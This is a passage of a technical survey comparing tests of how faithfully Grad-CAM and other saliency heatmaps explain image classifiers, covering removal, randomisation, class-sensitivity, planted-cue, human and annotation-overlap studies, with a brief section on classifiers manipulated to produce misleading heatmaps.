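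### Where Grad-CAM ranks

The same study measured all three scores for a ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet images. It tested Grad-CAM, RISE, occlusion, two methods based on pixel gradients, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the layers to the pixels.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Average drop (lower is better) |
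|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.499 | 0.132 | 13.87% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | 0.165 | 14.97% |
| LRP | 0.440 | 0.076 | 65.88% |
| Occlusion | 0.255 | 0.107 | 90.78% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.237 | 0.062 | 97.12% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.168 | 0.104 | 97.36% |

Grad-CAM ranks second of six methods on insertion and average drop but last on deletion. Insertion and average drop put the methods in the same order, while the rank correlation between the insertion and deletion orders is −0.66. Grad-CAM ranks above integrated gradients on insertion and below it on deletion, so someone who ran only one of these tests would base their recommendation on a ranking that the other test reverses.

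Smoothness explains much of this. When Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred the maps from integrated gradients, the average drop improved from 97.12% to 58.53%, but the deletion score worsened from 0.062 to 0.131. Grad-CAM's maps are already smooth because they are enlarged from a 7 × 7 grid. Pixel-gradient methods may get good deletion scores because they locate small, important details, or because they pick out scattered pixels whose removal disturbs the network whether or not it normally relies on them. Vandersmissen and Oramas note that adversarial attacks exploit the same sensitivity.

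Occlusion maps can serve as a reference for Grad-CAM, but they score poorly on insertion. On 2,000 ImageNet images, *Look at the Variance!* found insertion scores for occlusion of 0.154, 0.115, 0.152 and 0.135 on four networks, and a random baseline scored higher on three of them. Occlusion removes one patch and leaves the rest of the image, while insertion measures how the network responds to a few patches when almost everything else is missing. An occlusion map can therefore describe the effect of single patches accurately and still have a poor insertion score. RISE scored 0.439 to 0.546 in the same comparison, but it has some advantage on this test because it builds its map from the network's responses to partly hidden images.

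### Correlation over random subsets

Bhatt and colleagues proposed faithfulness correlation, which extends the occlusion correlation from single patches to groups. The test draws many random subsets $S$ of a fixed size, covers each subset and compares the fall in the score with the total heatmap value in the covered area:

$$\phi = \operatorname{corr}_{S}\Big(\sum_{m \in S} h_m,\;\; y^c(I) - y^c(I_{\setminus S})\Big)$$

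Here $h_m$ is the heatmap's value for patch $m$, and the correlation is Pearson's. Unlike deletion, this test uses the sizes of the values as well as their order.

If patches contribute independently, the falls in score add up, and covering groups gives no new information. In network A, the small network from earlier sections, the cells supply 8, 3, 0 and 0 points and Grad-CAM gives them 4, 0, 2 and 1. The correlation is 0.66 both for single cells and over all six pairs. Covering groups does give new information when patches can replace one another. In the photograph with two dogs, the score is the highest activation of a channel, which is 10 at the left dog and 9 at the right one. If two background patches are added, Grad-CAM's values are proportional to 10, 9, 0 and 0. Covering single patches gives a correlation of 0.64, because removing the right dog alone has no effect. Covering pairs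 gives 0.81, because one of the pairs hides both dogs.

A large difference between the two correlations indicates that patches interact, or that covering more of the image has disturbed the network. It is better to remove whole patches than scattered single pixels, which resemble noise. The result also depends on the subset size, so a study should report both the size and the number of subsets.

### Making removal less disruptive

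All of these tests run a network on images unlike its training data. Four other tests address this problem, three by changing the network.

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", comes from Hooker and colleagues. It computes heatmaps for all the training and test images, replaces the top-ranked pixels with a constant colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If $a_0$ is the original test accuracy and $a_t$ the accuracy after removing a share $t$ of the pixels, a summary over $n$ shares is

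$$\text{ROAR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}(a_0 - a_t)$$

A larger fall means that the removed pixels held information that the new network couldn't get from the remaining pixels. Hooker and colleagues found that several popular pixel-gradient methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. Their comparison didn't include Grad-CAM.

ROAR can give accurate heatmaps a low score. Suppose a network distinguishes doctors from nurses only by the stethoscope, and its heatmaps mark exactly that. Once the stethoscopes are removed from the images, the retrained network may learn to use hairstyles and lose little accuracy. The heatmaps would then score poorly, although they correctly showed what the original network used. ROAR measures which pixels carry information about the label in the dataset, which can differ from the pixels a particular trained network uses. It also requires a full training run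 for every method and every share of pixels removed, usually with several random seeds.

Retraining creates another difficulty, because the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. If the heatmaps for "ship" always mark a long horizontal band, a network can learn that a blank horizontal band means "ship". Rong and colleagues developed ROAD ("remove and debias") to reduce this leakage. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, and solves for all the removed pixels together so that the filled area blends in. It then measures the accuracy of the original network, without retraining. The filling works best for scattered pixels. Grad-CAM highlights large connected regions, and averaging across such a region leaves a smooth blob whose outline may still be visible.

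Hesse and colleagues repeated the occlusion test after training their network on images with a random patch missing, a method called in-domain deletion. The random patches don't depend on any heatmap, so their shapes cannot reveal the class. Grad-CAM lost its lead in this version.

F-Fidelity, a more recent test, also fine-tunes the network once on randomly masked images and uses it to compare all the heatmaps. It removes a random part of the highlighted region and, separately, a random part of the rest, never removing a larger share of the image than was masked during fine-tuning. If the heatmap is good, removing highlighted parts should cause a large fall and removing other parts a small one. The test can cover more than one patch at a time without moving far from the training images, but like in-domain deletion it evaluates a slightly different network from the deployed one.

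### Whether the tests agree

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett and colleagues checked whether a removal test ranks explanation methods in the same order on different images, whether variants of the test agree, and whether different tests agree. They found that the tests can be unreliable and inconsistent, so rankings based on them may be untrustworthy. The method with the best average score may score worse than others on many individual images.

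Vandersmissen and Oramas applied two of these checks, insertion and deletion, to ImageNet. Different settings of the same test mostly agreed, but the two tests did not agree with each other. They aligned the scores so that higher meant better for both, and report correlations of −0.62 to −0.84 between them across images. They conclude that the tests are based on opposite notions of a good explanation.

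That conclusion fits the comparison of the six methods, but the correlations across images may have a simpler cause. If a network recognises a photograph very easily, the probability stays high along both curves whatever the heatmap, so the image gets a good insertion score and a bad deletion score. A difficult photograph gets the reverse. Comparing each heatmap with a random order on the same image would remove most of this effect.

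Blücher and colleagues traced another part of the disagreement to the fill, using 40 ways of replacing the removed pixels. They remove the most important pixels first in one run and the least important first in another, and found that contradictory rankings arise when researchers use only one of these orders. Their remedy is to subtract the two areas:

$$\text{SRG} = \text{area}_{\text{least important first}} - \text{area}_{\text{most important first}}$$

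This symmetric relevance gain (SRG) ranked methods consistently across the fills. Inserting the top 30% of pixels onto a blank canvas gives the same image as removing the bottom 70%. With a single fill, the area under the curve for removing the least important pixels first is therefore the insertion score, and SRG is the insertion score minus the deletion score.

In the two-dog example, both heatmaps get 0.625, so the combined score doesn't favour either notion of importance. But it also doesn't show how the heatmaps differ, so it is better to publish the two areas alongside it.

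### Benchmarks from 2026

Papers that propose new explanation methods still usually include a table of these scores. *Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) combines a Grad-CAM map with a Score-CAM map and compares the result with six other methods. The paper's scores for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images are below, in percent.

| Method | Average drop | Increase in confidence | Insertion | Deletion |
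|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26.32 | 30.15 | 61.19 | 18.23 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 23.60 | 27.25 | 60.08 | 20.94 |
| XGrad-CAM | 22.53 | 29.15 | 64.48 | 18.30 |
| Score-CAM | 20.13 | 32.85 | 64.90 | 21.13 |
| Group-CAM | 19.29 | 32.25 | 65.48 | 17.86 |
| Union-CAM | 16.34 | 38.00 | 65.69 | 21.08 |
| Fusion-CAM | 13.25 | 42.25 | 67.12 | 19.26 |

Grad-CAM has the worst average drop of the seven methods but the second-best deletion score, ahead of Fusion-CAM. Fusion-CAM scores slightly higher than Group-CAM on the combined measure of insertion minus deletion, at 47.86 versus 47.62.

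Fusion-CAM's lead on average drop is partly built in. It weights each of its two source maps by

$$\beta = f_c(L \circ I) - f_c(I_{\text{black}})$$

where $L \circ I$ is the image multiplied by the map and $f_c$ is the network's output for the class. This is almost the quantity that average drop measures, so the method favours whichever map will do well on the test. Dekdegue and colleagues also tried several values for a noise threshold and report the main ImageNet result at 10%, the value with the lowest average drop on that dataset. Without any threshold the average drop would be 13.73%, still the best in the table. Fusion-CAM takes about 4.2 seconds per image, against 0.03 for Grad-CAM.

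Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM produce the same map at the last layer of a standard ResNet-50, but in this table their average drops differ by 3.8 points and their insertion scores by 3.3. The cause may be a different layer, normalisation or software. The difference in average drop is larger than the one between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, so differences of a few points in such a table need not come from the explanation formula.

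Gu and colleagues search directly for the regions that keep the class probability high, using many forward passes. In one example, the search raised the insertion score from 0.772 to 0.889. A method like this is bound to do well on insertion, so its insertion score isn't independent evidence that the map is faithful. The search is still useful for evaluating methods that need less computation, because it shows roughly how high a score is possible for an image.

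### Two applied studies

Applied papers often use removal tests to decide which heatmaps to show. *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) trains a small network to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) trains a similar one to recognise hand signs. Both papers compare Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ on 200 test images and conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful.

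| Task and method | Deletion | Insertion | Average drop | Increase in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants, Grad-CAM | 0.356 | 0.932 | 41.52% | 0.50% |
| Plants, Grad-CAM++ | 0.340 | 0.925 | 61.62% | 0.00% |
| Plants, random order | 0.225 | 0.902 | – | – |
| Signs, Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.71% | 7.50% |
| Signs, Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.40% | 0.50% |
| Signs, random order | 0.211 | 0.605 | – | – |

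The sign-language results are good evidence that Grad-CAM's ranking is informative. It clearly beats Grad-CAM++ and the random order in tests of both necessity and sufficiency. A hand fills only part of the frame, so removing it first makes a large difference.

The plant results are much weaker. On deletion, a random order beats both methods by more than 0.1. Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the image and the evidence is spread over it, so enough remains after a compact region is removed. Using random pixels may also have helped the control, because it spreads the damage over the whole leaf. In a separate experiment, strong added noise reduced this network's accuracy to about 20%. Blur did far less harm, with accuracy above 90% at four of the five strengths.

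That tolerance of blur also limits the insertion test, which starts from a blurred image in both papers. A random order scores 0.902, which suggests that the network recognises most leaves almost from the start. A good heatmap can therefore do only slightly better, and Grad-CAM's lead over the random order is only 0.03. Part of that lead may come from the choice of images, because the plant study tested the random order on 50 images and the heatmaps on 200.

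The two methods differ most on average drop, but this metric favours broad maps, and both papers describe the Grad-CAM++ maps as more compact. Ahmed and Syfullah argue that the broader maps describe the network better because it uses context around the fingers. That may be true, but an equally broad map chosen without looking at the network would also have a lower average drop, and neither paper reports this control. Grad-CAM++ beat Grad-CAM on average drop in the original ImageNet experiment and in the Fusion-CAM benchmark, so its poor result here probably depends on the network or the implementation. The two papers share two authors and use closely related networks, so their results aren't independent.

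### Ninety states of three networks

Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, studied whether heatmaps become more faithful as a network gets better. They trained VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the more recent ConvNeXt-Tiny on each of ten sets of 80 ImageNet classes, then selected three of the sets for evaluation. They took ten training snapshots of each network on each selected set, which gave 90 model states with accuracies from about 10% to 80%. They evaluated Grad-CAM and CRAFT, a method that breaks a network's activations into recurring concepts and locates these in the image.

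Faithfulness correlation showed no consistent trend with accuracy for either method on any of the three architectures. Grad-CAM's faithfulness may not depend on accuracy, or the test may be too noisy to detect a change. Reporting the correlation for a random map in each state would help distinguish these explanations.

The paper's abstract nevertheless says that faithfulness improved during training for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. This claim rests on two other scores, which are the fall in the prediction after removing the most relevant concepts and ROAR applied to concepts. The researchers computed both only for CRAFT, so neither is evidence about Grad-CAM. Part of the rise could also be automatic, because a network that is right 10% of the time has much less accuracy to lose than one that is right 80% of the time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because VGG-16 showed no such rise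 as its accuracy improved.

### A recommended set of tests

For one deployed network, the occlusion correlation, deletion and insertion tests together address the main questions with a reasonable amount of computation. For a ResNet-50, the tests can use the 49 patches that line up with the heatmap's cells.

| Test | Setting | Forward passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion correlation | 49 single patches, two fills | 98 |
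| Deletion and insertion | 49 patches in heatmap order, same fill for both | 98 |
| Random control | Five random orders for both curves | 490 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 100 random subsets of five patches | 100 |

The random control takes the most time, but the plant study shows why it is needed. A centre blob is a useful second control, as in the occlusion test. Repeating deletion and insertion with another fill shows whether the result depends on the fill. Faithfulness correlation is worth adding when an image contains several similar objects or a repeated texture.

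Average drop adds little to these tests. If a study needs it for comparison with earlier work, the binary version with a fixed share of pixels is safer. ROAR works for comparing explanation methods over a whole dataset, but not for checking a particular network's heatmaps. When retraining is possible, in-domain deletion or F-Fidelity is a good way to check whether unfamiliar masked images caused a result.

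A greedy search for the best patch ordering gives an approximate upper limit on the insertion score. At each step, it adds the patch that raises the class probability most. With 49 patches, this takes 49 + 48 + … + 1 = 1,225 forward passes per image, which is practical for a few dozen images. The search can miss the best combination, so the true limit may be higher.

A paper that publishes such results should state the network and layer, the class, whether the test used the class's score or its probability, the patch size, the step size and the share of the image removed. It should also state exactly what fill was used, whether it was applied before or after input normalisation, and how the software rescaled the heatmap and broke ties. Scores for Grad-CAM and its controls should come from the same images, and the paper should give the spread across images and the number of images on which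 Grad-CAM beat the random order. Mandal and colleagues also report that none of their 200 images produced an empty or uniform map, which is useful to check because such maps have no ranking to test.

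## Tests that do not remove parts of the image

Every removal test runs the network on damaged images, so a poor score can come from the heatmap or from the damage. Other tests leave the image whole. Some change the network's weights, the class or the training data and check whether the heatmap changes accordingly. Others compare the heatmap with what people see in the image.

### Randomising the weights

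An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness, without any training or neural network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that its output looks strikingly like some published kinds of heatmap. A heatmap can therefore look like an explanation without containing anything the network learned. Their test for this has four steps.

1. Compute the heatmap for a trained network.
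2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random numbers and compute the heatmap again for the same image.
3. Continue downwards, layer by layer, until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

A related test retrains the same architecture on randomly shuffled labels. The network memorises these labels to more than 95% training accuracy, but it does no better than guessing on new images. A map that depends on what the network learned should change substantially in both tests.

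Adebayo and colleagues ran the first test on an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet, which they randomised in 17 stages, and on small networks for pictures of digits and clothing. Grad-CAM passed, as its maps changed with the weights, and with shuffled labels they became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM showed no change however much of the network was random. For an X-ray from a bone-age dataset, the guided backpropagation images from a trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable. A possible explanation, from earlier theoretical work by Nie and colleagues, is that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

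Running this test properly takes more than one random draw, because the result can vary between draws. Network B, the example with global average pooling, has importance weights of 1 and 0 and a heatmap of 4, 0, 2 and 1. If random numbers in its linear layer change the importance weights to −0.5 and 1, the heatmap becomes 0, 3, 0 and 1.5, and its rank correlation with the original is −0.95. If they change the weights to 2 and 0.5, the heatmap becomes 8, 1.5, 4.5 and 3, which ranks the cells in the same order as the original.

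The verdict also depends on the measure of similarity. By the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, Grad-CAM's maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. One factor of SSIM is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant, usually 0.0009 for maps scaled from 0 to 1. Two unrelated patches with variances of 0.02 get a value of 0.02. Two unrelated patches that are almost flat, with variances of 0.0001, get 0.82. A Grad-CAM map enlarged from a small grid has many nearly flat patches, so this probably explains much of its high similarity. Rank correlation doesn't have this problem, and computing it on the original grid avoids the effects of enlargement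 too.

### Why Guided Grad-CAM fails here but led on occlusion

Guided Grad-CAM had the highest occlusion correlation in the original Grad-CAM paper, at 0.261, even though its maps barely change when the network's weights are randomised. This is partly because the two tests respond to different parts of the map, which combines a coarse heatmap with sharp detail from guided backpropagation. The occlusion test averages the map over patches, which removes most of the sharp detail, so the correlation mainly reflects the coarse heatmap. That would also explain why plain Grad-CAM scored almost the same. The randomisation test compares pixels, where the edges from guided backpropagation dominate.

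Guided backpropagation alone had a correlation of 0.168 with the occlusion maps, about two thirds of Grad-CAM's 0.254. If it depends as little on the weights of VGG-16 and AlexNet as on those of Inception v3, a picture that would look much the same for an untrained network can reach 0.168. This gives a rough baseline, which the original experiment lacked. Grad-CAM does better than this baseline, but only modestly, and much of Grad-CAM's correlation may come from the photograph rather than from what the network learned.

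Combining the two tests would show how much. This means correlating the trained network's occlusion map with heatmaps from several randomised copies, as in the earlier comparison with heatmaps from other trained networks. Each copy requires one forward and one backward pass, since it needs no occlusion map.

### How much a pass is worth

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that randomisation and removal tests rank methods very differently. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they replaced the 30 regions that each map ranked highest with blurred copies and tracked the network's output. Guided backpropagation did substantially better in this test than plain pixel gradients and integrated gradients, although it does worse than both under randomisation.

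The first of their two reasons is that noise does well on the test. Their analysis of SSIM shows that unrelated random maps have close to the lowest possible similarity, so a method that produces noise gets an excellent score. Pixel gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which raises their score without making them more faithful.

The other reason is that a randomised network still has much in common with the original. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores, because skip connections carry activations around that layer. A faithful heatmap shouldn't change much here. Large activations also tend to remain influential under random weights. By their theorem, if the activations in one group are at least five times as large as those in another group with an equal number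 of activations, the group with smaller activations has at most about a 6% chance of contributing more to a unit in the same direction. The feature maps below the randomised layers still respond strongly to the animal and weakly to the lake behind it, so a heatmap from the randomised network may well highlight the animal again.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) question the choice of images. ImageNet photographs usually show one centred object, so the correct map for a trained network may resemble the map for a random one. They trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a handwritten digit was missing. Guided backpropagation passed on this task, because its maps for the trained network looked clearly different from those for a random network. This weakens the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model, but it doesn't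 support using the method on ordinary photographs, where Adebayo and colleagues saw no change.

Neither critique tested Grad-CAM, and both accept that an explanation should depend on the model. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only to decide whether a method reacts at all, not to rank the methods that do. Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test, which shows that it is not just an edge detector but doesn't support any particular highlight. Even so, some Grad-CAM maps highlighted a part of the image the network couldn't use.

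*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two fixes. The first averages the maps over several slightly altered copies of the image, which reduces noise before the comparison. The second measures the map's entropy, roughly its complexity, before and after randomising the whole network. Noisy methods gain little from this version because their maps are already complex before randomisation.

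Researchers still use the basic test in 2026, with variations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends reporting at least one such check, and advises against basing strong claims about a model's reasoning on a largely insensitive method alone. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers and scores the change as one minus the absolute correlation between the two maps. This formula counts a completely reversed map as unchanged, so the signed correlation is safer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats a random network as a null hypothesis that any finding about a trained network should beat, but calls this a low bar. Partly trained networks and networks with only one random block are stricter comparisons.

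### Changing the class

A heatmap for "tiger cat" should depend on the class as well as on the network. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) computed heatmaps for a network's two most probable classes and measured the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in each. Unrelated maps would share about 5% of these pixels. For each network, they sampled 1,000 images, kept those the network classified correctly, and used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the median overlap was below 50%. A small p-value indicates that the method distinguishes the classes.

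The CASE paper also covers the top 5% of pixels and measures how much the probability of the class falls. The table compares Grad-CAM with CASE, the paper's own method, which passed the class test on all four networks with p-values below 0.0001.

| Network | Grad-CAM, p-value of the class test | Fall in probability, Grad-CAM | Fall in probability, CASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 0.136 | 0.141 |
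| VGG-19 | 1.0 | 0.133 | 0.132 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 0.87 | 0.192 | 0.205 |
| DenseNet-201 | below 0.0001 | 0.113 | 0.116 |

The one-sided p-value of 1.0 on ResNet-50 and VGG-19 means that the overlaps were clearly above 50%, whereas a high p-value usually means only that the evidence is insufficient. On these networks, Grad-CAM's maps for the two classes therefore peaked in much the same place. The cutoff exaggerates this somewhat, because 5% of the image is only about two and a half cells on a 7 × 7 grid. Two maps with the same brightest cell will overlap heavily even if they differ elsewhere.

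Whether Grad-CAM passed on DenseNet-201 depended on the layer. Williamson and colleagues first used the output of the last convolution, where fewer than 20 channels were active on average, and attributed the pass to sparse, selective features. But that convolution produces only 32 of the 1,920 channels that enter the final pooling, so the map leaves out most of the channels that determine the score. When they switched to the normalisation layer before the pooling, which contains all 1,920 channels, Grad-CAM failed with a p-value of 1.0.

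Similar maps for two classes can both be correct. The two most probable classes are often closely related, such as two kinds of striped cat, and the network may use the same head and body for both. Suppose a network with CAM's architecture and no bias gives "tiger cat" 6 points from the head and 4 from the body, and "tabby" 5 from the head and 4 from the body. Each map explains its own class's score exactly, and both peak at the head, but neither shows why "tiger cat" scored higher.

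Subtracting the maps does. The difference is 1 at the head and 0 at the body, which accounts for the whole lead of one point. This works exactly for the last layer of a standard ResNet, apart from the difference between the two biases, as long as one subtracts the maps before ReLU and normalisation. CASE follows a similar idea. It takes the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target, averages their gradients into $\bar\gamma$, and removes from the target's gradient $\gamma$ the part that points in the same direction:

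$$\gamma^{\perp} = \gamma - \frac{\langle \gamma, \bar\gamma\rangle}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

The fall in probability did not differ significantly between CASE and Grad-CAM on any of the four networks. A removal test may therefore not reveal that a method gives nearly the same map for every class, because covering the cat lowers the probability of "tiger cat" whether or not the map is specific to that class. The class test does not check whether the highlighted regions affect the prediction, so two different random maps would pass it easily.

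Grad-CAM separates two classes much better when they correspond to different objects, like the boxer and the tiger cat in the photograph that Selvaraju and colleagues use throughout their paper. Its weakness is mostly in separating rival labels for the same object, which is usually what someone needs to do to understand a mistake.

### Networks altered to mislead

The tests so far do not account for deliberate attempts to deceive the viewer. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, continued training a VGG-19, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 so that they would still classify ImageNet images correctly but produce misleading heatmaps. Some of the altered networks produced maps that highlighted the edges of the picture regardless of its content. Others swapped the maps for two classes, so that the explanation for "African elephant"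 highlighted a fire engine in the same image. Accuracy fell by only about two percentage points, and the effect held across the whole validation set. Networks altered to fool one explanation method often fooled others.

Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, changed the weights and architecture of a VGG-16 directly. Its accuracy stayed at 71.59%, but they could make its Grad-CAM heatmap show any picture they chose, including a smiley face. The most deceptive version produced the original network's heatmaps unless a particular sticker appeared in the image, in which case the heatmap highlighted the sticker. Inspecting heatmaps for photographs without the sticker would not reveal the change.

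These manipulations are possible because an importance weight measures how quickly the score changes with a channel's activations, not how much the channel contributes to the score. A channel can have a high weight and strong activations while the rest of the network cancels its effect. In a standard ResNet, the last-layer map before ReLU must still add up to the score minus the bias. But the receptive fields are so large that training can move evidence about the elephant into cells at the edge of the grid. The map would then correctly show which cells contributed to the score but mislead readers about where the evidence is in the image.

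Viering and colleagues say that Grad-CAM isn't "broken" for normally trained networks, since nobody designed it to resist tampering. They also argue that their altered networks are valid classifiers, so a general explanation method should be able to explain them. Both points seem right. The results don't suggest that ordinary training produces such deceptive maps, but they show that neither high accuracy nor a sensible-looking heatmap guarantees that the heatmap is faithful to the network. The randomisation test doesn't help here, because it assesses Grad-CAM's formula, whereas these attacks change one particular network. Grad-CAM had already passed that test when Heo and colleagues fooled it.

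Heo and colleagues describe a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race or sex. The developer alters the model to hide this from the explanations, rather than fixing it, and submits it to a regulator. The regulator can check accuracy on its own data but has no original model to compare with. In their demonstration, the altered classifier kept essentially the same accuracy, and its explanation gave no importance to either feature.

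Someone who receives a network from an untrusted supplier should therefore not accept Grad-CAM heatmaps as evidence that the network avoids a forbidden cue. Changing the cue and checking how the output responds gives better evidence. An occlusion map depends only on the network's outputs, so an attack that alters heatmaps but not outputs can't change it. A very low occlusion correlation would therefore be a reason to investigate. A supplier who expects the occlusion test could still train the network to respond differently to masked images, so the test isn't a complete defence.

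### Planting a known cue

People often use heatmaps to find out whether a network relies on something it shouldn't. A direct test of this use is to build a network with a known fault and see whether the heatmaps expose it. The tester adds an artefact, such as a small tag, to the training images of one class and trains the network. The tester then adds the tag to other images to confirm that the network relies on it. People who don't know about the tag look at the heatmaps and say whether they would trust the network. They also judge a second network, trained without the tag, so that the tester can measure how often they raise a false alarm.

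Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran experiments of this kind in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They found the explanation methods ineffective when the user didn't know in advance which artefact to look for, especially when the artefact was hard to see, like a blurred background. Heatmaps also sometimes made a network appear to rely on an artefact when it didn't. The heatmap methods they tested were based on pixel gradients, so their numbers may not apply to Grad-CAM. But blur is likely to be a bigger problem for Grad-CAM, because a cue spread over the whole image has no location for a coarse map to highlight.

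The doctor and nurse experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues looks like a counterexample, because heatmaps exposed a gender cue and retraining on balanced images improved accuracy. In one photograph added in the 2019 version of the paper, the biased and retrained networks both correctly answered "nurse", but the heatmap highlighted the face for the biased network and the short sleeves for the retrained one. In another, the biased network mistook a doctor for a nurse, and its heatmap highlighted the face and hairstyle. The retrained network answered correctly, and its heatmap highlighted the white coat and the stethoscope.

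This cue was easier to find than the ones in the 2022 experiments. It was visible and had a definite location, and gender is an obvious thing to suspect in images of doctors and nurses. The researchers also had a gender-balanced test set, where the low accuracy already indicated a problem. Counting errors separately for men and women would probably have revealed the cue without a heatmap. A highlighted face is also ambiguous, because a network could be using a surgical cap or the person's age. The case is good evidence that Grad-CAM can suggest a hypothesis worth testing, but it doesn't show how often users would find an unexpected cue or how often a clean heatmap would wrongly reassure them.

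Planted cues can also test the maps without human viewers. Yona and Greenfeld placed two small photographs side by side, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and one from another five that included baboon. They trained a ResNet-18 to name only the object from the first group, which it did with about 77% accuracy. For an espresso next to a baboon, the correct map should highlight the espresso. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation did this, while the maps from an untrained network covered both photographs. Someone could run the same experiment with Grad-CAM in an afternoon, though it would mostly test whether the map finds the right object. At 77% accuracy, the network also probably relied on the wrong photograph for some images.

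### Crowd workers

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies on a crowdsourcing site. In the first, workers saw visualisations of PASCAL VOC images that contained exactly two kinds of object, and had to say which of the two each visualisation depicted. The study covered 90 pairs of image and category, each shown with four methods, and each visualisation received nine ratings. Guessing would be right half of the time, so the 61.23% that workers got right with Guided Grad-CAM is a moderate success, and the 44.44% with guided backpropagation is no better than guessing.

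The other study tested whether explanations help people recognise the better of two networks. On PASCAL VOC, VGG-16 had a mean average precision of 79.09 and AlexNet 69.20. The study used only images where both networks gave the same correct answer, and 54 workers compared the two networks' visualisations on a scale from −2 to 2, where 2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable. The average was 1.27 for Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 for guided backpropagation.

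The workers favoured the better network, but the reason may have little to do with what it learned. Guided backpropagation alone scored 1.00, and Adebayo and colleagues found that its images hardly change when the weights are random. AlexNet starts with large filters that move four pixels at a time, while VGG-16 uses small filters that move one pixel at a time, so VGG-16's images may look sharper. Repeating the study with untrained copies of both networks would test this. If workers still preferred VGG-16, they would be responding to how its architecture affects the images, not to what the network learned.

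Neither study included plain Grad-CAM heatmaps. Both measure how useful and persuasive the pictures are, qualities that Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish from faithfulness. Persuasion can be harmful. In HIVE, a set of human studies that Williamson and colleagues cite, visual explanations could increase people's trust even when the model was wrong.

### Overlap with expert annotations

In medicine, the natural comparison is with a doctor's annotations. Saporta and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation*, compared seven explanation methods with outlines that radiologists had drawn around ten kinds of finding. They also had other radiologists mark the same images, to see how well human experts agree. One of their measures was the intersection over union,

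$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap G|}{|H \cup G|}$$

where $H$ is the highlighted area and $G$ the area inside the outline. The other was how often the brightest point of the map fell inside the outline. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small findings and those with complicated shapes, and Grad-CAM did better when the network was more confident.

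The coarse grid probably explains some of this gap. If a 16 × 16 pixel lesion lies inside one 32 × 32 pixel cell of a 7 × 7 grid and the map highlights exactly that cell, the IoU is 256/1,024, or 0.25, even though the map could hardly be more accurate at this resolution. A radiologist who drew a tight outline could score close to 1.

The benchmark is important for anyone who wants to use a heatmap to show a doctor where a lesion is. It is much weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the outline marks the disease whether or not the network used it. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap with an object therefore cannot measure faithfulness. If a network recognised pneumonia from a text marker that one hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays, a faithful map would have an IoU of 0.

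A low overlap can come from a network that uses the wrong evidence, a method that describes it badly or a grid that is too coarse, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. A high overlap is just as ambiguous, but recent applied work often treats it as evidence about the network. For example, Mandal and colleagues conclude from Grad-CAM maps that their plant-disease classifier relies on "lesion-bearing leaf regions rather than on background cues". They had agronomists verify the labels of their 12,432 images, which makes the classification results more credible but doesn't establish which parts of an image the network uses. A random order of pixels beat the same heatmaps on the deletion test. A direct test of the claim would replace the background behind the leaves, or the lesions themselves, and check whether the diagnosis changes.
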